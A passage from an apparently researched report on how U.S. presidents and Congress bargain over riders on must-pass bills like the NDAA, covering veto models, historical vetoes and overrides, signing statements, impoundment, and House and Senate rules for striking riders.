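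In their model, making a project that both parties want more valuable can reduce their combined benefit. Suppose the legislature's party also has two projects of its own. It gains 0.9 from the first, while the president's party loses 0.1. It gains only 0.01 from the second, while the president's party loses 0.99. If the shared project is worth 1 to each party, the president will accept the first extra project but not both, because the president's party would lose 1.09 from the two together. If the shared project becomes worth 1.1 to each, the legislature can add the second one too, and the combined benefit to the two parties falls from 2.8 to 2.02.

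An item veto would prevent this, but Fox and Polborn show that it would also prevent good bargains. Suppose each party has a project that gives it a benefit of 0.9 and the other party a loss of 0.1. Both parties gain if the two projects pass together. A president with an item veto would keep their own party's project and strike out the other, so the legislature would pass neither.

### Why Congress might withhold a clean bill

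The size of the rider that Congress can attach depends heavily on p in the signing condition. The president also wants a must-pass bill, and Congress could respond to a veto by sending the same text again, so members' reluctance to withhold the bill doesn't guarantee that p is close to 1. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that, when both sides know each other's preferences, repeated offers of this kind produce the same result as a single one. Under these assumptions p would be zero, because the president has no better option after a veto than before and Congress therefore gives up nothing.

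How much a rider changes the president's choice probably depends on who wants it and how much time is left. If only its sponsor cares about the rider, party leaders can easily drop it after a veto, however important the bill. A rider that one of the four Armed Services leaders demanded as a condition of the whole deal is harder to remove, because the other three may then want to reopen their own concessions. Some members may also prefer no bill to one without the rider. If leaders need those members' votes, the threat to withhold the bill is credible.

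Timing affects p because every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends in early January. A president who vetoes the NDAA in October leaves Congress two months to try again. After a veto in the last days of December, members might have to start again in the new Congress, perhaps under different leaders. Cameron and McCarty also expect fewer vetoes of important bills late in a session, partly because a president then gains less from looking tough in the next round.

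Congressional leaders can create some of this pressure themselves by holding a bill until the deadline or combining it with others, as John Thune's year-end package would do. *Gridlock, leverage, and policy bundling* (Lee, 2020) describes a slower version, in which a politician blocks a measure that everyone wants in order to bundle it later with a contested one. Congress may therefore pass less in the meantime, although people often defend bundling as a cure for gridlock.

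The model needs a different fallback for spending bills, because when one fails, Congress normally passes a stopgap. Suppose the stopgap is worth 60 to the president, the full bill is still worth 100, and p is 0.5. A veto now risks only 40, so the limit for a new rider drops from 60 to 30.

An old rider is safer than a new one, because the stopgap usually keeps it in force and the president can remove it only if Congress sends a clean full-year bill. With the same numbers, the limit for an old rider is 60, twice that for a new one. This may partly explain why the Hyde Amendment has outlasted presidents who wanted to end it. A new clause cutting off money for an AI rule would be easiest to remove in its first year.

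### Adding overrides

Congress can also override a veto, and the rider then becomes law anyway. Let o be the chance of this, and suppose the president loses 5 from the embarrassment of being overridden. An override can come within days, so assume the president loses this 5 instead of the 10 from a long fight.

Go back to the rider that costs 30, with p = 0.9. If Congress overrides the veto, the president ends up with 100 − 30 − 5 = 65. If the veto stands, it is worth 80, as before. With o = 0.8, a veto is worth 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80 = 68 on average. Signing is worth 70, so the president signs a rider that would have drawn a veto if Congress could not override. (If the president had to pay the 10 as well, the veto would be worth only 60.)

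The chance of an override affects the president's choice only if being overridden brings a loss of its own. Without that loss, an override would leave the president exactly where signing would, so the president would consider only what happens if the veto stands, and the limit would stay at 20. With a loss of 5, the limit rises to 40. When an override is certain, the president signs a bill with any rider, however small the loss from being overridden. Cameron and McCarty make this point about bills in general.

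Some presidents might veto a bill to be seen opposing a rider, even when they are sure to be overridden. Cameron and McCarty discuss work by Magar on politicians with this kind of motive. If being overridden brings the president a gain of 5 instead of a loss, the limit in this example falls from 40 to zero, and the president vetoes the bill over any unwelcome rider. An expected override is therefore a poor guide to what a president will do unless one also knows the audience for the veto.

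The two-thirds requirement lowers the odds that Congress will override a veto. American states differ in how many legislators it takes to override a governor's veto, and *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (2016) argues that governors should have more influence over budgets where the requirement is higher.

### When the president wants the rider

A president may support the rider, as Donald Trump did with the ban on state AI laws that negotiators kept out of the defence bill in December 2025. The majority then has to persuade minority senators, rather than the president, to accept the package, because it needs their votes to reach 60.

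Each of these senators can make the same calculation as the president, with different values. They weigh the harm they see in the rider against the value of the bill and any blame they may take for blocking both. They will give way if they think the majority would rather lose the bill than pass it without the rider. With 53 Republicans voting together, the majority needs only the seven Democrats who object to the rider least. Suppose eight Democrats put the rider's harm at 15, the rest put it at 60, and all of them have a limit of 20. The rider then passes.

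The minority still has some advantages over a president. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Senior Democrats on the committees can also refuse a rider in closed talks, before any public vote that voters could blame them for. With V = 100 and p = 0.9, removing the blame cuts the limit from 20 to 10. Even a minority that would eventually lose can use up time, and the majority may drop one clause to save several days. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel, 2018) shows that a right only to delay gives considerable influence when time is scarce, as it is in a lame-duck session.

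The minority can also make demands. *Legislative hostage-taking* models a minority party that refuses to pass a measure both parties want unless a divisive one passes too. The threat is credible only if the divisive measure benefits the voter, and carrying out the threat always leaves that voter better off. Fox and Polborn are more pessimistic about packages, but in their model the party adding projects already controls the legislature and does not have to worry about the next election.

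Threatening to veto a clean bill is a weak way for a president to force the rider through. Kiewiet and McCubbins's argument about spending applies here too, since a veto is much better at keeping things out of a bill than at putting them in. Let g be the rider's benefit to the president, d the president's loss from vetoing, and q the chance that Congress responds to the veto by adding the rider, with no bill otherwise. Signing the clean bill is worth V, and vetoing it is worth q(V + g) − d. With V = 100, d = 10 and q = 0.5, the veto makes sense only if g is above 120, which means the president would have to value the rider more than the entire clean bill.

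If the president were 90 per cent sure that Congress would give in, a benefit of about 22 would be enough. But a president would rarely be that confident about a rider that could not get 60 votes in the first place. Congress might also override the veto and enact the clean bill. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. A president who wants a rider can probably do more by offering the minority something in return. A reconciliation bill would avoid the filibuster, but the rider would then be subject to the Byrd rule.

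When Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, their leaders will decide what reaches the floor, so riders that Trump opposes may become more common. But any such rider on an NDAA or a spending bill will still need some Republican votes, and a package that wins them will be close to the 67 votes needed to override a veto. A partisan rider is therefore more likely to fail in the Senate than to be vetoed.

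### What the model leaves out

Must-pass bills usually carry many riders, and the president has to judge their combined effect. If the limit is 20, the president would sign a bill with either of two riders that each reduce its value to the president by 15, but would veto a bill with both. Congress can make room for a rider by adding something the president likes. Suppose a bill carries the rider that reduces its value by 30, and also a provision worth 15 to the president that a clean bill would not include. Signing is then worth 85 and a veto is worth 80, so the president would sign. The fate of a single clause may therefore depend on what else is in the package, which is one reason it is hard to predict from the clause's own merits.

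The model also treats Congress as one body, although a clean bill has to pass both chambers. If each chamber has a 0.9 chance of passing one, independently of the other, p is 0.81 and the president's limit rises from 20 to 29. If each chamber's chance is 0.8, p is 0.64 and the limit is 46. Disagreement between the House and Senate can therefore protect a rider even when neither chamber strongly supports it. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since members of the same party in the two chambers talk to each other.

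A veto may also affect later bills. If refusing one rider would spare the president 10 by discouraging later ones, the limit falls from 20 to 10. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by McCarty in which this reason for vetoing is strongest early in a presidency. When the president and Congress are far apart on policy, Congress therefore makes more concessions at first and fewer as the presidency nears its end.

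Neither side knows p. Members who want the rider have an incentive to say they will never pass a clean bill, so the president has reason to doubt them. The president's attitude to risk also matters. The formula values a 90 per cent chance of getting 100 at 90, but a president who strongly dislikes the risk of having no defence bill might sign a bill worth less than that. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) analyses brinkmanship in repeated bargaining of this kind, including cases in which the side making the offers likes to take risks.

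Finally, the president can sign the bill but issue a signing statement refusing to treat the rider as binding. *Breaking Bargains* (Moraguez 2015) notes that bargaining models usually omit signing statements, and argues that they make deals in Congress less stable because the president can undo part of a deal after members have voted for it. If a statement and slow enforcement halved the president's loss from the rider worth 30, the loss would be 15, below the limit of 20, and the president would sign. This only works for riders that the executive branch has to carry out. A president could delay a required report on AI chips, but a ban on state AI laws would still be federal law, and companies could ask a court to apply it.

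## What have presidents done when a must-pass bill carried a rider they opposed?

Presidents have fought most unwelcome riders by threatening a veto while Congress was still working on the bill. They have only occasionally vetoed must-pass bills. When a rider remained despite the threats, they usually signed the bill, and some then disputed the rider or did not carry it out.

### Threats against spending riders

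Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, traced riders on the annual spending bills from 1985 to 2008 and compared those that drew a veto threat with those that did not. They took the threats from Statements of Administration Policy, the memos in which the White House budget office gives Congress the administration's view of a bill. Kernell (2005), in *Introduction to SAPs*, reports that two budget officials had kept copies for their own use, and that their combined sets seemed complete back to 1985. The White House approves every threat in these memos, even one in which a cabinet secretary only promises to recommend a veto. According to Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric*, each threat comes with proposed changes that would let the president sign the bill.

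Presidents threatened vetoes over 261 of the 989 riders in the sample, according to the researchers' own summary, *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills to promote his policy agenda* (2016). More than four in five of the threatened riders began in the House Appropriations Committee. Bill Clinton threatened vetoes over 101 riders in his six years with a Republican Congress and none in the two years when Democrats held both chambers. George W. Bush, however, threatened vetoes over 66 between 2003 and 2006, when his own party controlled Congress.

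Hassell and Kernell estimate that Congress removed a rider before final passage 58 per cent of the time if it had drawn a veto threat and 18 per cent of the time if it had not. The estimates adjust for other differences between riders and don't count softening as removal. If veto threats caused the whole 40-point gap, they led Congress to remove roughly a hundred riders over 24 years that would otherwise have become law.

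The threats made little or no difference in the House. Hassell and Kernell found that in the Senate, the threats raised the likelihood of a filibuster by 14 per cent and the likelihood that the Senate itself would remove the rider by 15 per cent. The threats also made it 19 per cent more likely that the Senate would fail to pass its own bill and leave the matter to negotiators working on an omnibus. This is probably because the president's party can usually block a spending bill by filibuster in the Senate but not in the House. Those senators learn from a threat which riders the president is ready to fight over. They can then hold up the bill until the majority decides whether the rider is worth the delay, which gives the president most of the benefit of a veto without using one.

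The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a veto threat from that of the dispute behind it. Presidents tend to threaten riders that their own party already dislikes, and senators might have removed many of those anyway. *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider from Defense, Labor-HHS, Transportation-Housing Appropriations*, a fact sheet from Representative Bobby Scott's office, credits Democrats with removing dozens of riders that Donald Trump and congressional Republicans had wanted in the fiscal 2026 spending bills. The document is partisan, but if it is even roughly right, a Senate minority can remove riders that the president supports. In May 2026, 41 senators, the minimum needed to block a bill in a full Senate, tried to do so again with a letter against environmental riders, which Senator Jeff Merkley's office (2026) announced in *Forty-One Senators Push to Keep Harmful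 Environmental Riders Out of Appropriations Bills*.

Senators have sometimes relied on the veto instead of the filibuster. In 2016 Senate Democrats let spending bills advance partly because they expected Barack Obama to veto any with partisan riders. The Daily Signal's *Senate's First Spending Bill Expected to Advance Without Major Conservative Policy Rider* reprints a remark in which Dick Durbin, one of their leaders, called Obama "our backstop."

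Other weaknesses in the data could make threats look less effective than they were. Presidents make threats in speeches and letters to committees as well as in the budget office's memos. When Kernell checked the memos from the 1991–92 Congress against news coverage, they accounted for only 72 per cent of the bills that had drawn a threat from any of the sources. Some riders counted as unthreatened had therefore probably drawn a threat. A study of this design also cannot count the riders that members never proposed because they expected a veto, or show what a president gave up to get a rider removed.

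Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* (Guenther and Kernell, 2021) examined every veto-threatened bill that passed between 1985 and 2016, including bills that do not provide money. Threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted. Congress left out comparable provisions far less often when no president had threatened them. Provisions that presidents disliked were again more likely to come from the House, and the Senate was more willing to accommodate presidents. The study covers only bills that passed, so it offers little evidence about threats that helped to kill a bill.

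The wording of a veto threat also matters. Some memos say that the president will veto the bill, and others that senior advisers would recommend a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* compared the two for bills other than spending bills. Bush vetoed seven of the eight bills that reached him after a threat in his own name, but only one of the seventeen that reached him after a threat from advisers. Most threatened bills never reached the president. The comparison does not track bills that Congress later folded into other bills, so it is a poor guide to riders, but it does suggest that a president is open to bargaining when the threat comes from advisers.

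Veto threats can also do presidents less political harm than the usual warnings about public opinion imply. Groseclose and McCarty earlier found that a president's approval fell by about two points after the veto of a major bill. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, collected 36 poll questions on whether a president should carry out a particular veto threat. On average, 39 per cent of respondents said yes and 48 per cent said no. But in the polls that recorded party, support averaged 54 per cent among the president's partisans and 29 per cent among the opposition's, so much of the disapproval comes from people who were unlikely to vote for the president's party anyway.

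### Carrying out the threat

Clinton carried out his threats in 1995, when Republicans attached an increase in Medicare premiums to a stopgap spending bill. He vetoed the bill on 13 November, and agencies closed the next day. Five days later Congress passed a stopgap without the increase, but Clinton had to accept the goal of balancing the budget within seven years. In December he vetoed three full-year spending bills, partly because of riders on environmental rules, and a second shutdown lasted 21 days. Polls showed that more people blamed Congress than the president. In terms of the bargaining model, Republicans overestimated how much the fight would hurt Clinton.

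Presidents have vetoed the annual defence authorisation six times. Towell (2015), in *Presidential Vetoes of Annual Defense Authorization Bills*, describes the first four.

| Fiscal year | Veto | Main objection | What Congress did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Carter, 17 August 1978 | $1.93 billion for a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier | Passed a bill without the carrier, signed 20 October |
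| 1989 | Reagan, 3 August 1988 | Cuts to missile defence and other limits on nuclear weapons programmes | Removed the disputed provisions, signed 29 September |
| 1996 | Clinton, 28 December 1995 | An order to have a national missile defence ready by 2003 | Removed the order, signed 10 February 1996 |
| 2008 | Bush, 28 December 2007 | A clause letting victims of Saddam Hussein's government seize Iraqi assets | Kept the clause but let the president waive it for Iraq, signed 28 January 2008 |
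| 2016 | Obama, 22 October 2015 | $38 billion placed in a war account to avoid spending caps | Raised the caps in a separate law and trimmed the bill, signed 25 November |
| 2021 | Trump, 23 December 2020 | No repeal of Section 230; the renaming of bases | Overrode the veto on 1 January 2021 |

Towell records the 2007 clause as dropped, but the final act includes it as section 1083, along with a new waiver that Bush used the day he signed. The compromise let victims keep a right to sue other governments that sponsor terrorism while protecting Iraq, the one government Bush was worried about.

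After each of the first five vetoes, the president signed a new bill within about nine weeks. Congress has evidently not been willing to go without an NDAA to save one clause, so in the bargaining model a clean or nearly clean bill was very likely. This does not prove that other presidents would have done as well, since presidents presumably veto when they expect to win. But the first five vetoes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a president must accept whatever is in the NDAA.

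Few of these disputes were about riders in the strict sense, since aircraft carriers and missile defence belong in a defence bill. When Obama vetoed his bill, the administration called the war account a "slush fund tactic", as Johnson (2015) reported in *Obama Blocks Defense Bill in Consequential Veto*. The Heritage Foundation's *An NDAA Veto Unlike Any Other* complained that no president had previously rejected a defence authorisation over something unrelated to defence policy. Bush's veto over lawsuits against Iraq is arguably an earlier example, and it is the only one of the six in which the president objected mainly to a clause that could easily have been a separate bill.

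### The 2020 veto and override

Trump had warned for months that he would veto the fiscal 2021 bill because it required the Pentagon to rename bases that honoured Confederates. The Hill's *Congress overrides Trump veto for the first time* points out that both chambers included this requirement in their first versions, so negotiators had no disagreement to settle. On 1 December 2020 Trump also demanded that the bill repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability for most of what their users post. Otherwise, he tweeted, "I will be forced to unequivocally VETO the Bill" (quoted in Boston 25 News, 2020).

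James Inhofe, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, also wanted to repeal Section 230. But he said that Democratic opposition made it impossible to add a repeal, and that the only alternative was to have no NDAA for the first time in 60 years, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Congress sent Trump the bill without the repeal. The House had passed it 335 to 78 and the Senate 84 to 13. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump vetoes key defense bill calling it gift to China* described these margins as lopsided, and both were well above two-thirds.

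Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December, the last day the Constitution allowed. His message, which the Congressional Record (2020) prints in full, begins with Section 230 and then covers the bases. He also objected to a cap on the military construction money a president can divert in an emergency, to an amendment that he said would slow the spread of 5G networks, and to limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea. He called the troop limits unconstitutional. He did not mention the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the bill also contained.

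The House overrode Trump's veto by 322 votes to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, according to SpaceNews. The House cast nine more votes against the bill than it had on passage, and the Senate cast the same number. It was the first time Congress had overridden one of his vetoes. The cap on emergency construction money and the troop limits became law with the rest of the bill, according to Aviation Week's *Senate Delivers Trump Rebuke By Overriding Defense Bill Veto*.

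The timing of Trump's late-December veto weakened his position, because the Congress of 2020 had to finish by 3 January. Members who might have preferred a compromise could only override the veto or let the bill die. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, told colleagues in a speech quoted by AP that they would complete the bill "one way or another" before the Congress ended. Clinton and Bush had also vetoed defence bills in the last days of December, but in odd-numbered years, when the same Congress came back in January and could pass a revised bill. A veto of the fiscal 2027 bill at the end of December 2026 would leave Congress with the same choice as in 2020.

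Four days after his veto, Trump signed an omnibus spending and pandemic relief bill that he had called a disgrace. He had wanted larger payments to households and less foreign aid, and got neither. Without his signature, agencies would have begun to run out of money the following night. He said he would send Congress a copy marked with the items he wanted removed, but this had no legal effect on the act.

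### Guantánamo

Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, to be closed within a year of his taking office in January 2009. Closing it meant moving some detainees to the United States and the rest abroad, and members of both parties disliked bringing any to the United States. In May 2009, the Democratic-controlled Senate voted 90 to 6 to deny him the money for the closure.

The NDAA for fiscal 2011 barred the Pentagon from spending money to bring detainees to the United States and set strict conditions for sending them anywhere else. Obama objected but signed it in January 2011, saying the armed forces needed the rest of the bill. His administration threatened to veto each of the next two defence bills over their detention clauses. The first threat led Congress to change a clause that required military custody for some terrorism suspects, but the transfer limits stayed, and he signed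 both bills. Hassell and Kernell's account of veto threats may explain why the limits survived. A threat works only if a group of senators is ready to hold up the bill, and too many Democrats supported these limits.

Obama then shifted to constitutional objections. LSE's *Why divided government means we should expect President Biden to be more* (2023) found that presidents were increasingly using such objections in veto threats on foreign policy, and Obama also used them in signing statements. In December 2013 Congress loosened the rules for transfers abroad in the NDAA. The defence secretary could approve a transfer after making certain findings, but had to notify several committees at least 30 days beforehand. Obama signed this NDAA too, with a statement that the rules would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances". A few weeks later Congress added a limitation rider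 to the defence spending act that barred the act's money from paying for a transfer "except in accordance with" the section of the NDAA that contained the notice rule.

On 31 May 2014 the Pentagon sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had held since 2009. It notified the congressional committees in letters dated the same day. Nine Republican senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the transfer was legal.

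GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had violated the rider by spending money on a transfer without giving the required notice. The Pentagon had argued that the rider blocked money only for transfers that were unlawful under the NDAA, and that a missing notice did not make a transfer unlawful. GAO replied that the rider required compliance with the whole NDAA section, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice rule meaningless. Because the rider left no money for such a transfer, the Pentagon also broke the Antideficiency Act, the law that closes agencies during a funding gap, by spending $988,400 on it.

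The Pentagon also argued that the rider was unconstitutional in this case because waiting 30 days would have interfered with the president's duty to protect an American soldier. GAO declined to rule on that argument, saying that it presumes enacted laws are constitutional and is not the place to decide otherwise. No court settled the question. A detainee had challenged the transfer rules that spring, but a district judge dismissed his claim for lack of standing.

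Little happened to the Pentagon as a result. The Antideficiency Act requires an agency to report a violation to Congress and the president, but a GAO spokeswoman said the opinion itself would lead to no further measures, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. The act also has criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but prosecutors are not known to have ever used them. The Pentagon kept defending the exchange, and its spokesman said it had only "a fleeting opportunity" to save Bergdahl, according to The Week's *GAO*.

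The riders still had some effect. Obama reduced the number of detainees from 242 to 41, almost entirely by sending them to other countries, and Guantánamo was still open when he left office. His administration had brought one detainee, Ahmed Ghailani, to New York for trial in 2009, but it brought no others to the United States after the flat ban became law in January 2011. The administration obeyed that ban for the remaining six years of his presidency, but broke the notice rule the first time it had a strong reason to. A flat ban of this kind is harder to break unnoticed, since the Pentagon would have had to prepare a prison and move dozens of men into it in full view of Congress.

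### What a president can do after signing

A 1988 Justice Department opinion, *The President's Veto Power*, compared Congress to an author and the president to a publisher, who can refuse a manuscript but cannot edit it. Presidents come close to editing when they issue signing statements, in which they typically list clauses that may be unconstitutional and say that the executive branch will interpret them to preserve the president's powers. The statement does not change the law, but agencies learn from it which clauses the White House would prefer not to have strictly enforced.

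In 2007, GAO examined 19 provisions of the fiscal 2006 spending acts to which Bush had objected in signing statements. It found that agencies had carried out ten as written and failed to carry out six. The other three had not yet been triggered. GAO could not tell whether the signing statements had caused the failures, since agencies also fail to meet requirements that no president has objected to.

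Many of these objections concern clauses that require an agency to get a congressional committee's approval before it acts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive branch in this way without passing a law. Congress still enacted more than 3,000 such clauses after the ruling, according to Roll Call's *Reconsidering the Presidential Signing Statement* (2007). Presidents still declare them void, but agencies often ask the committees for approval anyway.

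Courts give the signing statement itself little or no weight, but they do judge the president's constitutional argument and sometimes accept it. In 2002 Congress put a clause in a State Department authorisation bill that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. Bush signed the bill but said in a signing statement that the clause interfered with the president's power over foreign relations, and the State Department refused to apply it. The parents of a boy born in Jerusalem sued. In 2015, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the Supreme Court agreed with the executive branch and struck the clause down.

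Clinton went further with the replacement defence bill he signed in February 1996, which required the armed forces to discharge members with HIV. He called the requirement unconstitutional, asked for help in removing it, and told the Justice Department not to defend it in court. Congress repealed it that April, before any discharges took effect.

An administration can read a clause narrowly instead of defying it. The Army renamed nine bases under the law that Congress had passed over Trump's veto. In 2025, back in office, Trump restored all nine old names. Fort Bragg now officially honours Roland Bragg, a private who fought in the Second World War, rather than the Confederate general Braxton Bragg. The Pentagon found other soldiers with suitable surnames for the rest. This seems to satisfy the words of the statute while undoing what its sponsors wanted. Courts can reject a narrow reading,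 as an appeals court did with the medical marijuana rider in *McIntosh*, but only if someone injured by the reading challenges it in court. The defendants in *McIntosh* were facing prison, and probably no one suffers a comparable injury from the name of a fort.

Delay is harder still to challenge. Under a 2004 Supreme Court ruling, a federal court can order an agency to take an overdue step only if the law requires that specific step. Courts also generally let the executive branch decide whom to prosecute or fine. In April 2024 Congress passed a foreign aid package that included a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Trump took office three days later, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and repeatedly extended the order during the year. The law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only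 if a sale was well under way. No court made the administration enforce the ban.

When a clause provides money, a president can try not to spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president withhold funds for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers a request to cancel them. If Congress does not agree, the administration has to release the funds. GAO found in 2020 that the White House budget office had broken this law by withholding military aid to Ukraine. In 2025, GAO found further violations, including the withholding of money for vehicle chargers and for Head Start, a preschool programme.

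In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The money would expire at the end of the fiscal year, before the 45 days ran out, so he could block the spending without a vote. GAO considers this tactic illegal. Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit the funds, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let it withhold about $4 billion while the case went on. The majority thought that the 1974 act probably prevents private groups from bringing this kind of suit. If the courts adopt that view permanently, enforcement will depend mainly on GAO, which can sue under the act. At the time of the order, GAO had sued only once, in 1975, and had dropped the case after the money was released. The fifteen-year term of GAO's head ended in December 2025, which allowed Trump to nominate a successor.

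If an agency disregards a rider, Congress can cut its budget the following year without going to court. In 2011 a rider barred the White House science office from spending anything on bilateral work with China. The Justice Department advised that the rider was unconstitutional where it affected diplomacy, and the office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. GAO found that this spending violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act. Congress then cut the office's budget for the next year by about a third.

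## Which House and Senate rules can remove a rider?

Members who oppose a rider can try to remove it before the bill reaches the president. Both chambers have rules against provisions that don't belong in a bill, and a member enforces them by raising a point of order, an objection that a provision breaks a rule. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed without a vote on its merits.

However, someone has to object for these rules to remove a rider. The Senate's presiding officer has no general duty to police the rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025) explains. A clause that breaks a chamber's rule is still valid law once Congress has enacted it.

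When a senator does object, the presiding officer usually rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who tracks past rulings. (The House has its own.) Any senator can appeal to the full Senate, which normally decides by simple majority, although opponents can often filibuster the appeal. Reversing a ruling under most budget rules takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60. The Senate seldom reverses its presiding officer, partly because each reversal sets a precedent that the other party can use later.

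A Senate majority can sometimes act against the parliamentarian's advice. In May 2025 Senate Republicans wanted to cancel the federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the national ones. The parliamentarian had advised that a fast-track procedure, which needs only a simple majority, did not cover the waivers. The presiding officer put two points of order about the procedure to a Senate vote instead of ruling on them, and the majority decided both in its own favour.

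### Germaneness in the House

House Rule XVI forbids amendments "on a subject different from that under consideration". The House adopted its first such rule in 1789, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*. Any member can object to an amendment under the rule, and if the presiding member upholds the objection, the amendment is removed and the rest of the bill stays. The rule does not cover the text a committee sends to the floor. A ban on state AI laws would probably violate the rule if offered as a floor amendment to the NDAA, but opponents could not use the rule on the floor against a ban already in the committee's bill.

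House leaders who want an unrelated amendment can waive the germaneness rule. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the House usually adopts a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate and can waive points of order in advance. Adopting it takes a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), if a special rule waives germaneness for an amendment, any member can force 20 minutes of debate and a vote on whether to consider the special rule. This is a small obstacle, because a united majority will win that vote.

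On 12 November 2025, the House voted 213 to 209 for a special rule that waived all points of order against the Senate's text of the bill that ended the shutdown (House Rules Committee Democrats, 2025). Members who objected to the bill's clause on senators' phone records therefore could not raise a point of order against it.

### Policy in House spending bills

House Rule XXI bars provisions that change existing law from general appropriations bills and from amendments to them. If a member successfully objects to a clause in the bill, that clause is removed and the House can still consider the rest. The rule allows limitation riders, which restrict how the bill's money can be spent, because Congress has no obligation to fund everything it has authorised. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) gives an example from the fortifications bill for fiscal 1910. The chair ruled out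 an amendment requiring that all material bought under one provision "shall be of American manufacture", but allowed it after the sponsor rewrote it to bar spending any money in the bill on material made elsewhere.

However carefully it is worded, a limitation can cover only the money in the bill, and only for the period the bill funds. It cannot widen an agency's legal powers or make officials investigate or decide something that no existing law requires them to. The House once considered denying highway money to any state that had not satisfied the agriculture secretary that it had adopted "modern means and devices" against accidents. The chair ruled this out because no law required the secretary to judge what was modern. Words such as "unless", "until" and "if" make a limitation suspect, and its sponsor must show that it is proper.

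Even a proper limitation can be hard to offer on the floor. Members can't offer a new one until the House has read the whole bill for amendment, and the majority leader can then move to end the amending process before anyone offers it. Getting the limitation into the Appropriations Committee's text is much easier.

The House also makes an exception for some policy provisions that save money. William Holman, a representative from Indiana, proposed the exception in 1876. In its standing form, it covers germane provisions that reduce the amount of money in the bill. The saving must follow necessarily from the provision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Holman Rule (House Rule XXI, Clause 2(b))* (2023), giving an agency the power to dismiss staff would not qualify, because the agency might not dismiss anyone.

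In 2017 the House widened the exception for that Congress to cover cuts in the number or pay of federal officials. In 2018 a member used this version to propose cutting the salary of Mark Gabriel, who ran a federal power agency in the western states, to $1. The amendment was in order, but the House rejected it by 276 votes to 139. The House again adopted a separate order on the Holman rule for 2025 and 2026. Members could use the exception to abolish a federal AI office and remove its budget, but it would not cover a ban on state AI laws, because the ban would not save any of the money in a spending bill.

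Rule XXI has had less effect than its wording suggests. Most spending bills of the past two decades have come to the floor under special rules that waived nearly all points of order against them. Special rules can also protect particular amendments, or treat an amendment as adopted once the House adopts the special rule. The House does not count continuing resolutions as general appropriations bills, so Rule XXI does not apply to them. Rule XXI mostly stops floor amendments that the leadership has chosen not to protect.

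### The Senate's version and its germaneness defence

Senate Rule XVI (a different rule from the House's Rule XVI) bars legislation in the Senate's amendments to general appropriations bills. It also applies to continuing resolutions that fund more than one agency. Any senator can object to an amendment, and if the presiding officer agrees, the whole amendment is removed, even if only a small part of it breaks the rule. If the presiding officer agrees with an objection to a committee's amendments in a bill it has reported, the bill goes back to the committee.

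Rule XVI has no 60-vote waiver. The Senate can set it aside by unanimous consent or suspend it by a two-thirds vote after notice, but a sponsor usually has an easier option. Before the presiding officer rules, the sponsor can claim that the amendment is germane to legislative language the House has already put into the bill. The presiding officer then checks whether the House text contains anything to which the amendment could conceivably be germane. If it does, senators vote at once on whether the amendment is germane, and a simple majority can save it. If it doesn't, the amendment falls without that vote.

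A House rider can therefore help senators even if the Senate dislikes its exact terms. Suppose House leaders waive their own rule and pass a spending bill that overrides state AI laws for one year. A senator who wants a ten-year ban on those laws can argue that it is germane to the House clause. If the House bill had contained no AI policy, the senator would probably have had no basis for that argument.

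This rule hardly worked for a few years. In 1995 the Senate overruled its presiding officer to allow an endangered species amendment to a defence spending bill. The vote set a precedent that in effect let senators attach legislation to any spending bill. The Senate reversed the precedent in July 1999 by 53 votes to 45.

A dispute from December 2025 shows why the rule still worries leaders. John Thune wanted unanimous consent to bring up a package of five spending bills. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, objected, partly because it contained provisions within the jurisdiction of the committee he chaired. One would have let the government transfer 4.4 acres of national parkland to either Virginia or Washington, D.C. Thune's alternative was to offer the package as an amendment to a defence spending bill that the House had already passed. But *How to Find Rule XVI Violations in Minibus* (Legislative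 Procedure blog, 2025) pointed out that the House bill might contain nothing to which the parkland provision was germane. In that case, a single successful objection would have blocked the whole package.

The blog advised senators to search long spending bills for telltale words such as "notwithstanding" and "is amended". A senator who finds a violation can threaten to raise it unless leaders allow a vote on the senator's own amendment. The threat works because almost every funding bill contains some legislation. Senators cannot make this threat against a conference report on a spending bill, because no Senate rule keeps legislation out of those reports.

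### Amendments after cloture

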